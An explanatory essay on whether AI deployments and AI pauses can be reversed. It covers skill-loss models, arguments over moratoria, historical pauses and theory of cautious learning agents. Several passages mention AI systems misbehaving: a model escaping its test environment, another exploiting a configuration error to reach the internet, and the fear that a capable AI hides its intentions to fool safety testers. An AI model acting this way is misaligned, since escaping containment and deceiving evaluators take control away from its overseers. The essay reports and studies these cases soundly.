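The threshold for returning depends on how fast people relearn, and doubling that speed raises it from 0.32 to 0.49. Faster forgetting doesn't change this threshold, but it makes it easier for a group to become dependent. Two groups with the same share of AI users and the same average skill can end up in opposite states, because skill held by people who still work unaided counts for about three times as much as skill held by AI users, who are losing theirs. A laboratory that wants to be able to go back should therefore keep some engineers reviewing code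 by hand, rather than rely on what its AI users remember.

Lambiotte then adds exploration. At each comparison, a person has a small chance of picking a way of working at random, perhaps out of curiosity or because the AI tool is unavailable.

| Chance of a random choice | People return to unaided work if b is below | AI takes over if b is above |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 0.5% | 0.40 | 0.91 |
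| 2% | 0.48 | 0.82 |

Exploration makes it easier to leave either state. It helps a dependent group return to unaided work, because a few people are always relearning the job and others can copy them. But it also lets AI replace expert work that is worth more, because people who have just stopped using AI lower the average result of those working unaided.

A temporary advantage can then have permanent effects. Lambiotte raises b from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, then lowers it again to 0.6. With 2% exploration, the group always recovers if the boost lasts 15 weeks and always stays dependent if it lasts 17. With 0.5% exploration, the tipping point is about 24 weeks, because AI use starts from a smaller minority.

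These results come from a model that Lambiotte did not calibrate against field data. The five-week adaptation time is illustrative, and many professional skills probably fade much more slowly. The people in the model copy one another without thinking ahead, and they have no manager who could pay them to relearn. If widespread use makes AI-assisted work less distinctive and so less valuable, returning to unassisted work becomes easier.

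There is some field evidence that skills fade. Lambiotte cites research linking habitual use of satellite navigation to a decline in spatial memory. Lambiotte also cites a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall. It also did not measure how quickly the doctors could recover their skills, which in Lambiotte's model determines whether a return is possible.

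### A scale of reversibility

Acemoglu and Lensman gave each sector a fixed probability of being stuck with a new technology. For most AI deployments, that probability likely rises with time in use, as customers build products around a model and staff lose practice. The June withdrawal came after three days, so we can infer little from it about what would happen after a year. The table orders deployments from easiest to hardest to undo, and its last column is partly inference.

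| Deployment | How quickly it can stop | What is lost if it ends after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the developer's computers, with an older one still available | Hours | The newer model's extra abilities, and the time users spent adapting to it |
| Model embedded in a company's product | From almost at once to about six months | The engineering work of replacing and retesting it |
| AI that has taken over work staff used to do | Hours for the AI, but months or longer to restore the skills | Quality and speed while people relearn, and some knowledge for good if the experts have left |
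| Agent that can delete data or send money | Minutes | Whatever it wrongly deleted or sent that no backup or bank can restore |
| Published weights | Never, for copies already made | The developer's support and updates; the model and any misuse of it continue |

One deployment can belong in several rows. Suppose a company has let its accountants go and now uses an AI agent, running on a developer's computers, to pay its invoices. The company can stop the agent in minutes, but it will need to hire new accountants and may never recover a mistaken payment.

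## Whether pauses and bans end

Waiting for information is useful only if someone acts on it afterwards. In the deployment example, waiting was worth 30 because the laboratory would adopt a good agent as soon as research identified it. Suppose instead that its managers would lift the hold after a good result only with probability e. Waiting is then worth 30e and deploying now is still worth 16, so waiting is better only if e is above about 53%.

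Proposals to pause AI development also depend on the pause ending. Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced work so that safety research could catch up, as New Vision reported in *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). Critics doubt that a pause would stay temporary.

### Barnett's argument

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Barnett was unsure whether a brief pause would do good or harm, but thought one could easily turn into a long pause.

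If governments demand proof that a system is safe before they lift a pause or ban, developers may never be able to provide that proof. Many people fear that a capable AI would hide its intentions, in which case a good test result could mean either that the system is safe or that it has fooled the testers. Barnett did not expect anyone to meet such a standard within six months, and doubted that anyone would within decades.

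The ban would also attract people who support it for reasons other than safety, and evidence that AI had become safer would not change their minds. Workers might want the ban to protect their jobs, and some people would prefer things as they are.

Lifting the ban could also become more frightening with time. If computer chips kept improving during the ban, developers could train far more powerful systems when it ended than when it began. A government that foresaw this jump might extend the ban again.

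A ban can be implicit. American companies can legally build nuclear power stations, but US nuclear capacity has hardly changed since 1990. Barnett attributes this partly to regulators who could keep tightening their requirements with no obvious limit.

Barnett also argued that a pause lasting many decades would probably require worldwide surveillance, because training a powerful AI gets cheaper every year. This is hard to reconcile with the nuclear example, since the United States stopped building reactors without becoming a police state. If a few countries do most of the innovative work in an industry, strict rules there can slow it everywhere. AI may be harder to contain, because researchers can work remotely and anyone can copy software. But the more easily ordinary regulation can hold back AI, the more plausible a long pause becomes and the less oppressive it would have to be.

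### Why supporters don't want an end date

Many supporters of a pause agree that it could last a long time and see nothing wrong with that. Nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, so a pause with a fixed end date might end too soon. One supporter wrote that a real global pause would end when the world agreed either that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China, as Lifland explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). It thinks the slowdown needs to last many years. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Otherwise, the restrictions would stay until developers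 knew with high confidence how to build dangerous systems safely.

Others call for a prohibition rather than a pause, so the possibility that it will last is hardly an objection to their proposal. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, calls for one now, without waiting for another warning.

The disagreement is partly about how dangerous AI is. One reader of Barnett's argument thought a pause of several decades would be worthwhile even if it gave only a 20% chance of becoming 80% sure that AI was safe. That is reasonable for someone who expects unrestricted AI to kill everyone. Barnett considered the evidence for such a catastrophe weak, so he gave more weight to the medical and economic progress that people would lose.

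They also disagree about what people would learn from the extra time. In the same debate, one person defended delay as a way to preserve options, and another asked whether that reasoning would have meant delaying the Industrial Revolution. The reply was that people at the time could not have used the extra information, but that delay might have been right if they could. The Arrow-Fisher-Henry argument also depends on people being able to use what they learn.

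Supporters have a good answer to Barnett's point about proof. Regulators could shrink the ban gradually by approving particular systems for particular uses and keeping the rest restricted, without first having to declare all advanced AI safe. Similarly, a government can ban nuclear weapons tests while allowing the laboratory research that improves power stations.

However, someone has to grant those approvals. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls stopping all progress "red-lighting" and approving further steps "green-lighting". In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) expects green-lighting to be harder to arrange between countries, because an international body would have trouble judging whether a system was safe unless governments shared algorithms they would rather keep secret. Negotiators may therefore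 be tempted to agree on a halt first and leave approvals for later, which would create the kind of ban Barnett fears.

### Bostrom's list of failures

In the models from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a short pause is often optimal, but Bostrom lists 14 ways a real one could go wrong. If a pause came too early, for example, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when pausing would help more. An exemption for national security could push AI development into military programmes, where the public would know less about it.

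One of the most serious possibilities is that a brief moratorium hardens into a permanent ban, or that governments keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. Bostrom suggests that this could happen because people care much more about what happens today than about anything later. Suppose that a launch feels like a loss of 30 on the day and brings a gain of 50 a year later, and that the people in charge give everything after today half weight. Launching today then seems to be worth

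−30 + (0.5 × 50) = −5

while launching next year seems to be worth

0.5 × (−30 + 50) = 10

They decide to launch next year. When next year comes, the figures are the same and they postpone again.

A launch could be postponed forever even if everyone is consistent. The people who control the decision are seldom old or sick enough to favour an early launch. By the time they are, younger people with their own reasons to wait may have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition between developers would usually prevent this, so the danger is greatest under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

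Work could also move elsewhere. A pause that binds only some developers gives the others time to catch up, and they may be less careful or operate under less cooperative governments. If researchers hid their work to avoid the rules, outsiders could no longer check it.

The third problem is the jump that Barnett describes, known as an overhang. Better algorithms would make the jump larger, and society would have had no chance to adapt to the intermediate systems.

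A supporter of a pause replied that most of this list describes pauses that fail, and that a successful one would also stop progress in hardware and algorithms. Stopping both would prevent the overhang, but governments would have to control much more, including research that needs only a few people and an ordinary computer. More industries would also have to be restarted afterwards.

A restart might be too weak rather than too abrupt. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that recent progress depends on a rush of investment that a pause would halt, and that investors are easily frightened and might not come back. This risk and the overhang are partly alternatives, because a restart is likely to be abrupt if companies keep building data centres during the pause and slow if they stop.

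How likely a pause is to end depends on who imposes it. A developer ahead of its rivals can use some of its lead to pause for safety work, and has a strong reason to resume when they catch up. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, but notes that the leading developers are at most a few months apart. A government moratorium can last longer. A tightly enforced international ban can last longest, because no country would still be developing AI and showing the others the benefits they were missing. The pauses that are best at stopping dangerous work are therefore also the most likely to continue after they are no longer needed.

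### Voters who do not know whether they will gain

*Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) shows that the hot stove effect can keep even a single rational decision-maker in the status quo permanently. Groups have further reasons to keep the status quo.

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that a majority can reject a reform that would benefit a majority. In a version of their example, a company's 100 employees vote on whether to end a ban on AI tools. Forty already know that they would gain $200 a month. The other 60 include 20 who would gain the same amount and 40 who would lose it, but nobody knows who is in which group.

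| Employees | Number | Actual result for each | What each expects before the vote | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know they will gain | 40 | +$200 | +$200 | For |
| Unsure, would gain | 20 | +$200 | −$67 | Against |
| Unsure, would lose | 40 | −$200 | −$67 | Against |

If the ban ends, each unsure employee has a one-in-three chance of gaining and a two-in-three chance of losing, for an average loss of $67. The ban therefore survives by 60 votes to 40, without anyone making a mistake or being averse to risk. Yet ending it would make 60 employees better off and gain the staff as a whole $4,000 a month.

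Uncertainty can also lead people to accept a bad reform. Suppose that ten employees know they would gain $300, while 20 of the other 90 would gain $300 and 70 would lose $67. The 90 don't know which group they are in, so each now expects to gain about $15, and all 100 vote to end the ban. Voters can correct this mistake, because the 70 soon discover that they have lost and can vote to bring the ban back. In the first case, voters mistakenly keep the ban, so nobody learns who would have gained, and a second vote would have the same result.

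Fernandez and Rodrik had trade policy in mind. In Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, authoritarian governments opened the economy to trade against the wishes of business, which later became the strongest defender of the change. A comment on their article, also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004), adds that a reform can create its own supporters, because people move into the activities that benefit from it. So later support doesn't prove that the reform was right. People who had rebuilt their careers around AI might vote to keep it even if, with full knowledge, they would have rejected it at the start.

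If the employer could promise to compensate the losers, the first vote would change. Each winner could give up $140 a month, which would raise $8,400, more than the $8,000 the losers need. But such a promise is hard to make credible, because the winners will be a majority once the ban ends.

### Voters who fear losing control

In that example everyone finds out at once. *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici, 2010) studies groups whose members find out at different times and can vote again at any moment. They choose between a safe option that benefits everybody equally and a reform that suits only some people. Anyone who has a success with the reform knows that it suits them. The others become more doubtful the longer they go without one.

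Each voter has two worries. If most people turn out to be winners, they will keep the reform for good and the losers will be unable to leave, which Strulovici calls the "loser trap". If winners are slow to appear, the doubters may end the reform even for people who have already benefited, which Strulovici calls "winner frustration". Someone deciding alone has neither worry, so they will experiment for longer.

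Suppose that the safe option pays s = 1 a year. The reform suits 60% of people, for whom it pays g = 2 a year on average, in the form of a success every five years or so. It pays the others nothing. With the future discounted at 10% a year, a person who could decide alone would give up when the probability that the reform suits them had fallen to

μs / (μg + g − s)

where μ is the discount rate divided by the yearly rate of successes, or 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. That gives 25%, which the person would reach after about seven and a half years without a success.

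In a very large group, one voter has almost no influence over later decisions and so can't count on being able to use what they learn. Unsure voters therefore support the reform only while its expected payoff is at least as high as the safe one, and they stop when their estimated chance of gaining falls to s/g, or 50%. This happens after two years, when 20% of the group have had a success and want to continue, but the other 80% vote to go back. Had the reform continued, 60% would have gained over time, and the average payoff would have been 1.2 a year instead of 1.

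A different voting rule could solve this. Strulovici proposes that the share of votes needed to continue start low and rise on a schedule that everyone agrees to in advance. In this example, the reform is worthwhile overall if it suits at least half of the group. If it suited exactly half, 16% of the group would have had a success by two years, 32% by five and 43% by ten, so the rule could require those shares of the vote at those times.

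People may not behave quite as the theory predicts. In *Collective experimentation*, Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2020) had groups make such choices in a laboratory. The theoretically best rule for their version barred voting partway through the experiment, but groups did better under ordinary majority voting.

Strulovici's result also depends on the kind of news people receive. When groups learn from bad news, such as an accident, they may experiment for too long instead of too briefly. Much of the important news about AI could be this kind. Both models leave out harm to people who have no vote, so they cannot show that a company or country is wrong to keep a ban that protects others.

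Rules for resuming AI development may need care. If every country in an agreement had to approve each new step, none would fear being forced to go along with the others, but one government with doubts could end a trial that was going well for the rest.

### Four moratoria

Governments and scientists have paused other technologies. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some gain-of-function research, experiments that could make influenza or two kinds of coronavirus more dangerous. The table compares these pauses with two European ones.

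| Moratorium | Start | Condition for lifting it | End | What people learned meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | A better assessment of the hazards, or ways to contain the organisms | February 1975 for most experiments, with safety rules | How to match precautions to risk, for instance by using weakened bacteria |
| US funding of gain-of-function research | October 2014 | A review of risks and benefits, and a new policy | December 2017, with extra review of the riskiest projects | Which experiments carried most risk, and how little data existed on laboratory mistakes |
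| Older German nuclear reactors | March 2011 | A three-month safety review | June 2011 on paper, but a law to close all reactors replaced it | German reactors had better protection than Fukushima's against floods and power cuts, but some were vulnerable to aircraft crashes |
| European approval of genetically modified crops | October 1998 | New rules on labelling and tracing | May 2004 for imported food, though farmers still grow very little | Publicly funded research found no greater risk than from conventional breeding |

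The recombinant DNA pause comes closest to what advocates of waiting expect a pause to achieve. It lasted seven months and ended at a conference in Asilomar, California, where scientists agreed to resume most of the work under precautions. They had learned enough to restart carefully but still knew little about the hazards. The evidence that persuaded regulators to relax the rules came mainly from experiments done after the pause. One experiment, published in 1979, showed that bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious than the virus itself.

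The gain-of-function pause lasted over three years, although it affected only 21 projects and officials exempted ten of them during that time. In May 2025, a presidential order again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function experiments until the government had written a new policy.

Barnett cites Germany as an example of a pause that officials meant to be temporary. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan, the government shut its oldest reactors for three months, and parliament then voted to close all the country's reactors. The last three stopped in April 2023. The example is imperfect because a 2002 law had already set a nuclear phase-out, which the government had postponed only months before the accident, so the pause mostly revived an earlier policy. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that air pollution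 from the fossil fuels that replaced nuclear power killed about 1,100 people a year.

Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops ended only formally. Five governments had said they would block approvals until new labelling rules were ready. Once the rules arrived, the European Union approved a type of sweetcorn for import. But in 2015 it let each country ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and most did. Much of the opposition had causes other than labelling.

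The Soviet Union broke the 1958 pause in nuclear weapons tests in September 1961 and tested the largest bomb in history the following month. A 1963 treaty then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground. Because of that treaty, Barnett also lists the 1958 pause among the moratoria that became lasting bans, although the pause had failed before the ban replaced it.

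### What distinguishes the pauses that ended

We can't use these cases to estimate how often moratoria end, because writers choose them to make a point. People remember famous bans, but few outside a laboratory hear about a project it held back for a month. The count also depends on what we mean by a pause ending. Germany's original three-month order expired on time, but the reactors stayed closed, so the case could be counted either way.

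The cases differ most clearly in who wanted the work to resume. Berg and the other scientists who called for the 1974 pause used recombinant DNA themselves and had no good substitute for it. German voters could get electricity from other sources, and European shoppers could buy conventional food that was just as cheap, so few of them felt they were missing anything. A deadline alone does not seem to be enough to end a pause or ban, since Germany had one, and a favourable review was not enough either.

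The scientific pauses were also narrower. Berg's group asked for a halt to two kinds of experiment, and the American government withheld money from a short list of projects. A reviewer could decide whether a given experiment was safe enough with the right precautions, which is much easier than settling whether a country should have nuclear power. But with so few cases, many other differences would explain the outcomes equally well.

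Recent pauses at AI companies resemble the scientific ones. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). It stopped again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The second pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI resumed after tightening security and cutting off internet access during this training. It wanted to resume and could meet the condition for doing so by itself, as Anthropic could when it added a filter to end the June withdrawal of Fable 5.

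Pauses like these show that a developer can stop and start again. They provide little evidence about government bans, which a developer cannot lift. They may also end before anyone has learned much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lifland estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

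Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests as a legal requirement, would delay it by about two months. These figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a repeated short wait can achieve more than a single longer pause. Each waiting period also ends automatically, so nobody has to prove that the model is safe before work can resume. However, this means the wait can end before the safety questions are answered.

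## What theory proves about cautious learning agents

Voters can keep a poor policy because nobody finds out who would gain from a change. A learning agent can get stuck in a similar way, because its rule for choosing actions determines what it finds out. Researchers can state such a rule exactly and prove what behaviour it leads to. Their proofs concern idealised learners, some of which would need unlimited computing power, so they do not predict how a particular language-model agent will behave. They are useful mainly for showing which guarantees a designer can hope to combine.

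In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly takes an action, observes what happens and receives a reward, a number it tries to maximize over time. Much of the theory assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. But real environments contain **traps**, which are states from which the agent cannot return to the states it left, as when a robot drives off a cliff or a coding agent deletes the only copy of a database.

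### Agents that try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops the ergodic assumption and examines what happens to an agent that explores thoroughly. The paper considers "asymptotically optimal" agents. In any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, such an agent's expected future reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best available from its current position.

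This standard is undemanding because an agent is judged only "from its current position." Nothing good is available inside a trap, so an agent that has fallen into one meets the standard whatever it does. Researchers already knew that agents built to stricter standards fall into traps. Cohen and colleagues proved that, under one assumption about the environment, an agent that meets even this weaker standard, called an asymptotically optimal agent, ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

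Under the theorem, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some point the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity with even a small fixed chance of bringing it about. Cohen and colleagues call the agent "incapacitated" when the inaccessible event is its own destruction. An agent can be incapacitated in this sense without losing anything useful, as with a chess program that cannot destroy itself. But an autopilot that could not crash the aircraft whatever it did would no longer be controlling it.

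Rewards range from 0 to 1, and the assumption, called No Heaven, is that no course of action in the real environment brings rewards close to 1 forever. An agent that had found such a course of action could stop looking for anything better. The theorem holds even without this assumption for the asymptotically optimal agents that researchers had already designed.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an asymptotically optimal agent has endless opportunities to press a red button but presses it only five times. Now consider a second environment that is identical to the real one until the sixth press, when the agent starts receiving the maximum reward forever. The agent has the same experience in both environments, so it behaves the same way and never presses a sixth time. In the second environment, its expected reward therefore never approaches the best available. This means it is not asymptotically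 optimal there, although by definition it should be.

The same argument works for any other number of presses and for any behaviour a program could carry out, so the agent must try everything infinitely often, as long as it keeps getting the opportunity. If each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 presses and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

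The second environment is absurd, so the theorem is of limited use to a practical designer. Anyone who could rule out paradise buttons in advance would not need an agent that keeps testing for them. The result applies only to agents that must do well in every computable environment, however strange, and people do not hold themselves to that standard. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He did not jump, though it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

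### Agents that never find out

An agent can also fail by being too sure that any change is dangerous. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, an idealised agent that gives every computable environment some initial probability, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it gains experience, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. They proved that the initial probabilities, called the prior, can keep the agent following almost any policy.

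A dogmatic prior can be built around any policy that a program could carry out, however poor. The prior gives high probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives any reward again after the agent first departs from it. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment and the normal ones produce the same observations, so nothing the agent sees can make it doubt that departing would end all reward.

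Suppose the agent is 91% sure the threat is real and expects the policy to earn 0.11 out of a possible 1. Departing from the policy is then worth at most 0.09, even if the alternative would earn the maximum in a normal environment. The agent therefore stays with a policy that may earn only a ninth of what is available. It will consider leaving only if it comes to expect less than 0.09 from the policy.

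The agent reasons correctly from all its evidence and chooses the best action given its beliefs, but it generally learns the value only of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter built their prior to prove a point, and no sensible designer would choose it. A milder version could arise by accident, for instance if training taught an agent to expect disaster from any unfamiliar step. Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration eases the problem. But enough exploration to guarantee optimality in every environment would expose the agent to the dangers in Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

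### Good learners that give up

An agent can settle on the worse option without holding any extreme belief. The economist Michael Rothschild showed this in 1974 for a shop that must choose between two prices and does not know how many customers would buy at each. The shop plans perfectly and accounts for what it will learn from each customer's decision, but it may still end up charging the less profitable price forever. After an unlucky run at the better price, another trial no longer seems worth the profit it would risk, so the shop stops collecting the evidence that would correct its estimate. Economists call this incomplete learning.

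Cohen and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The second action either never gives a reward, or gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a 50% probability to the second action never giving a reward, 25% to it giving 1 from the start, and the remaining 25% to later starting points. It discounts rewards by 10% per step.

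An immediate trial of the second action is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe, so the agent should experiment early. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets no reward, the chance that the action will ever yield one falls to 1 in 103. Another trial is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never makes one. By the same calculation, the agent would never try the action again after a failure at step 9 or later. If the action starts yielding rewards at step 1,000, the agent will have given up by then and will get half the reward it could have. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

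Learners that judge an option only by its average so far give up much more often. Suppose a familiar option always earns 10, while a new one earns 20 with 60% probability and otherwise nothing, for an average of 12. A learner keeps using the new option as long as its average so far is at least 10. Four in ten learners give up after a single trial. Two in three give up eventually, by a standard result about random walks, and they never discover the mistake because they no longer try the new option.

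If the new option had only a 40% chance of earning 20, it would be worse than the familiar one, and every learner would eventually drop it. The only lasting error is therefore giving up on a new option that is better, which is the hot stove effect again.

### A budget for exploration

**Conservative exploration** is a compromise between these extremes. The agent may try new actions only while its total reward stays above a set fraction of what the incumbent policy would have earned. Wu and colleagues, who invented the cautious website manager, worked out the theory for bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses from the same list of options whatever it chose before, so there are no traps.

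Let μ₀ be the baseline's average reward per round, and a the fraction of it that the agent may lose. After every round t, the agent must satisfy

expected reward so far ≥ (1 − a) × μ₀ × t

The agent's budget is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. Each round in which the agent uses the baseline adds a × μ₀ to the budget. Trying another option changes the budget by that option's reward minus (1 − a) × μ₀.

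Suppose the baseline earns 10 a round and the agent may lose up to 10% of that. The agent knows nothing about a new option, so it must allow for a reward of 0. Each baseline round adds 1 to the budget and a failed trial uses 9, so the first trial comes after 9 baseline rounds. If the agent may lose only 1%, each baseline round adds 0.1 and a failed trial uses 9.9, so the first trial comes after 99 rounds. An agent with only 50 rounds would never try the new option, even if the option earned 1,000 a round.

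The wait is shorter if the agent knows that the option cannot be worthless:

| Share the agent may lose | Least the new option could earn | Baseline rounds before the first trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 9 |
| 1% | 0 | 99 |
| 1% | 5 | 49 |
| 1% | 9 | 9 |

In the third case, an agent with 50 rounds first tries the option in the last round, when it can no longer use the result. In the fourth case, tests beforehand establish that the option will earn at least 9. This lets an agent that is allowed to lose 1% start exploring as soon as one that is allowed to lose 10% but has no test results.

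One trial is seldom enough, because rewards vary from round to round. If the agent needs 20 trials to rule out an average of 0, it will finish them in round 200 at the earliest with a 10% loss limit, and in round 2,000 with a 1% limit. This holds even if the option averages 12, because the agent cannot count on those earnings until it has enough evidence.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, calculates a range for each option that very probably contains its true average. It first picks the option whose range extends highest, which favours options that have been tried little. Before using that option, it calculates what the budget would be if every new option it has used earned only the bottom of its range. If the budget might fall below zero, the agent uses the baseline for that round instead. The first step protects the agent from the hot stove effect, because a good option that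 starts badly still has a wide range, and the agent picks it again once the ranges of the other options have narrowed.

Researchers measure the cost of learning as regret, the expected reward that an agent loses compared with always using the best option. With average rewards between 0 and 1, Conservative UCB very probably has a regret, over n rounds with K alternatives to the baseline, of at most the order of

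√(nKL) + KL / (aμ₀)

where L grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is the regret of the ordinary algorithm, which has no constraint. The second is the price of caution, and halving the permitted loss doubles it. Both terms grow more slowly than n, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Given enough time, the agent spends almost none of it on a poor baseline. A conservative bandit can therefore hold back too long when time is short, but in a long run it escapes lock-in.

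A simpler method is to use the baseline until the budget exceeds any loss an ordinary learning algorithm might cause, and then start learning. This multiplies the main term by a factor on the order of 1/(aμ₀), which is 20 when the baseline earns 0.5 and the agent may lose 10%. Conservative UCB does better because it starts its trials as soon as the budget allows one.

No algorithm can entirely avoid the regret that caution adds. Wu and colleagues proved that, over a long enough run, any algorithm that satisfies the constraint will have regret at least of the order of both K/(aμ₀) and √(Kn) on some set of options. Conservative UCB is therefore close to the best possible in the worst case. The lower bound applies even to an algorithm that has to meet the constraint only in the final round. In simulations, however, such an algorithm did very well, because it could explore early and make up the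 loss afterwards.

How much reward the agent gives up also depends on the baseline policy. In each extra round it follows the baseline, it gives up the difference in reward between the baseline and the best option. This loss is small when the baseline is nearly as good as the best option and grows as the baseline gets worse.

If the manager lowers the percentage of reward the agent may lose as runs get longer, the agent may never get to use what it learns. Suppose the manager will accept the loss of one round's reward, spread evenly over the whole run. In a run of 1,000 rounds, the agent may then lose 0.1%, and it first tries an unknown option in round 1,000. In a run of 2,000 rounds, it may lose 0.05%, and it first tries the option in round 2,000. Under this rule, the first try comes in the last round however long the run is.

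Caution sacrifices less reward when the options are related. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) studies problems such as choosing advertisements, where each option has measurable features and its average reward is a weighted sum of them, so trying one advertisement teaches the agent about the others. The paper proves a limit on the number of baseline rounds that does not grow with the length of the run, although it rises at least with the square of the number of features.

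Kazerouni and colleagues also point out that even a long record of the baseline may contain little information about other options, because it covers only what the baseline does. Learning about those options is therefore mostly dependent learning.

### Why the guarantee fails where there are traps

The budget works in a bandit problem because a failed trial loses at most one round's reward. In most real tasks, an action also changes the agent's situation. Suppose an agent earns 10 a round for 99 rounds, then steps into a trap where it earns nothing. Its total stays at 990. If it may lose 10%, it needs a total of at least 9 for every round that has passed. It meets this constraint through round 110 and breaks it in every round after that. Before the agent entered the trap, its budget was 99, enough for 11 failed trials in a bandit problem, but the losses in the trap continue every round and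 eventually exceed any finite budget.

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* describes another difficulty, which arises even without traps. A bandit agent whose budget runs low can rebuild it by returning to the baseline. But in a task where actions have lasting effects, the baseline policy may perform badly from wherever exploration has taken the agent. A delivery robot in an unfamiliar district with a low battery gains little by resuming its usual route. An action can therefore look safe for one step and still lead to a state from which the agent cannot meet its performance guarantee.

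The guarantee for CUCRL2, the algorithm in that paper, holds only in ergodic environments. The limit on how long it uses the baseline depends on the longest average time any policy would take to get from one state to another. In an environment with a trap, that time is infinite, so the limit is meaningless. In an ergodic environment, regret over T steps grows like √T, as it would without the constraint. The time spent on the baseline may also grow like √T, much faster than in a bandit problem.

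In a simulation of stock control for a warehouse that held six items, the baseline ordering rule earned an average of 0.565 per step and the best rule earned 0.603. CUCRL2 satisfied its constraint at every level of caution tested, while the unconstrained algorithm often broke it early in the run. Nothing in the simulation was irreversible. When the paper appeared, it was still an open question whether any conservative algorithm could do without the ergodic assumption in a task that never restarts.

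The problem is easier if the agent is reset at regular intervals, as it might be in a simulator, because the effects of a mistake then end with the episode. Cohen and colleagues compare this with childhood. Parents try to make a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child might break an arm but not a neck. The parents hope that by the time the child leaves home, it will know which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to investigate.

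### Agents that ask a mentor

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two unfamiliar actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The choice is irreversible, so the agent cannot safely find out which is which by trying one, and no algorithm can guarantee a good result without further assumptions. The agent needs information from elsewhere, which might come from a mentor, a person or trusted program that can show it what to do.

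Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that plans for the worst but can hand control to a mentor. The agent assigns a probability to each environment it might be in. It selects the most likely environments until their combined probability reaches, say, 95%, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across them.

An agent this pessimistic would hardly explore, so before each action it estimates how well the mentor might do. It bases this estimate on an environment and a model of the mentor, both drawn at random from its beliefs. The mentor chooses the action if the estimate is sufficiently higher than the agent's own worst-case value, or if that worst-case value is zero.

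Cohen and Hutter proved that, in the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's would be from the same situation, while the probability that the agent asks for help falls to zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause any given event. This holds for every event that is not too hard to compute relative to the environments the agent considers, so the designers do not have to specify which disasters they fear.

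The proof uses an idea similar to the dogmatic prior. For any event that has not yet happened, the agent considers an environment that matches the real one until the event occurs and then gives no reward. The agent cannot rule out this environment from its experience, so if it is pessimistic enough, it avoids the event. A mentor can keep this avoidance from being permanent. If the mentor causes the event and the rewards continue, the agent learns that this particular environment is not the real one.

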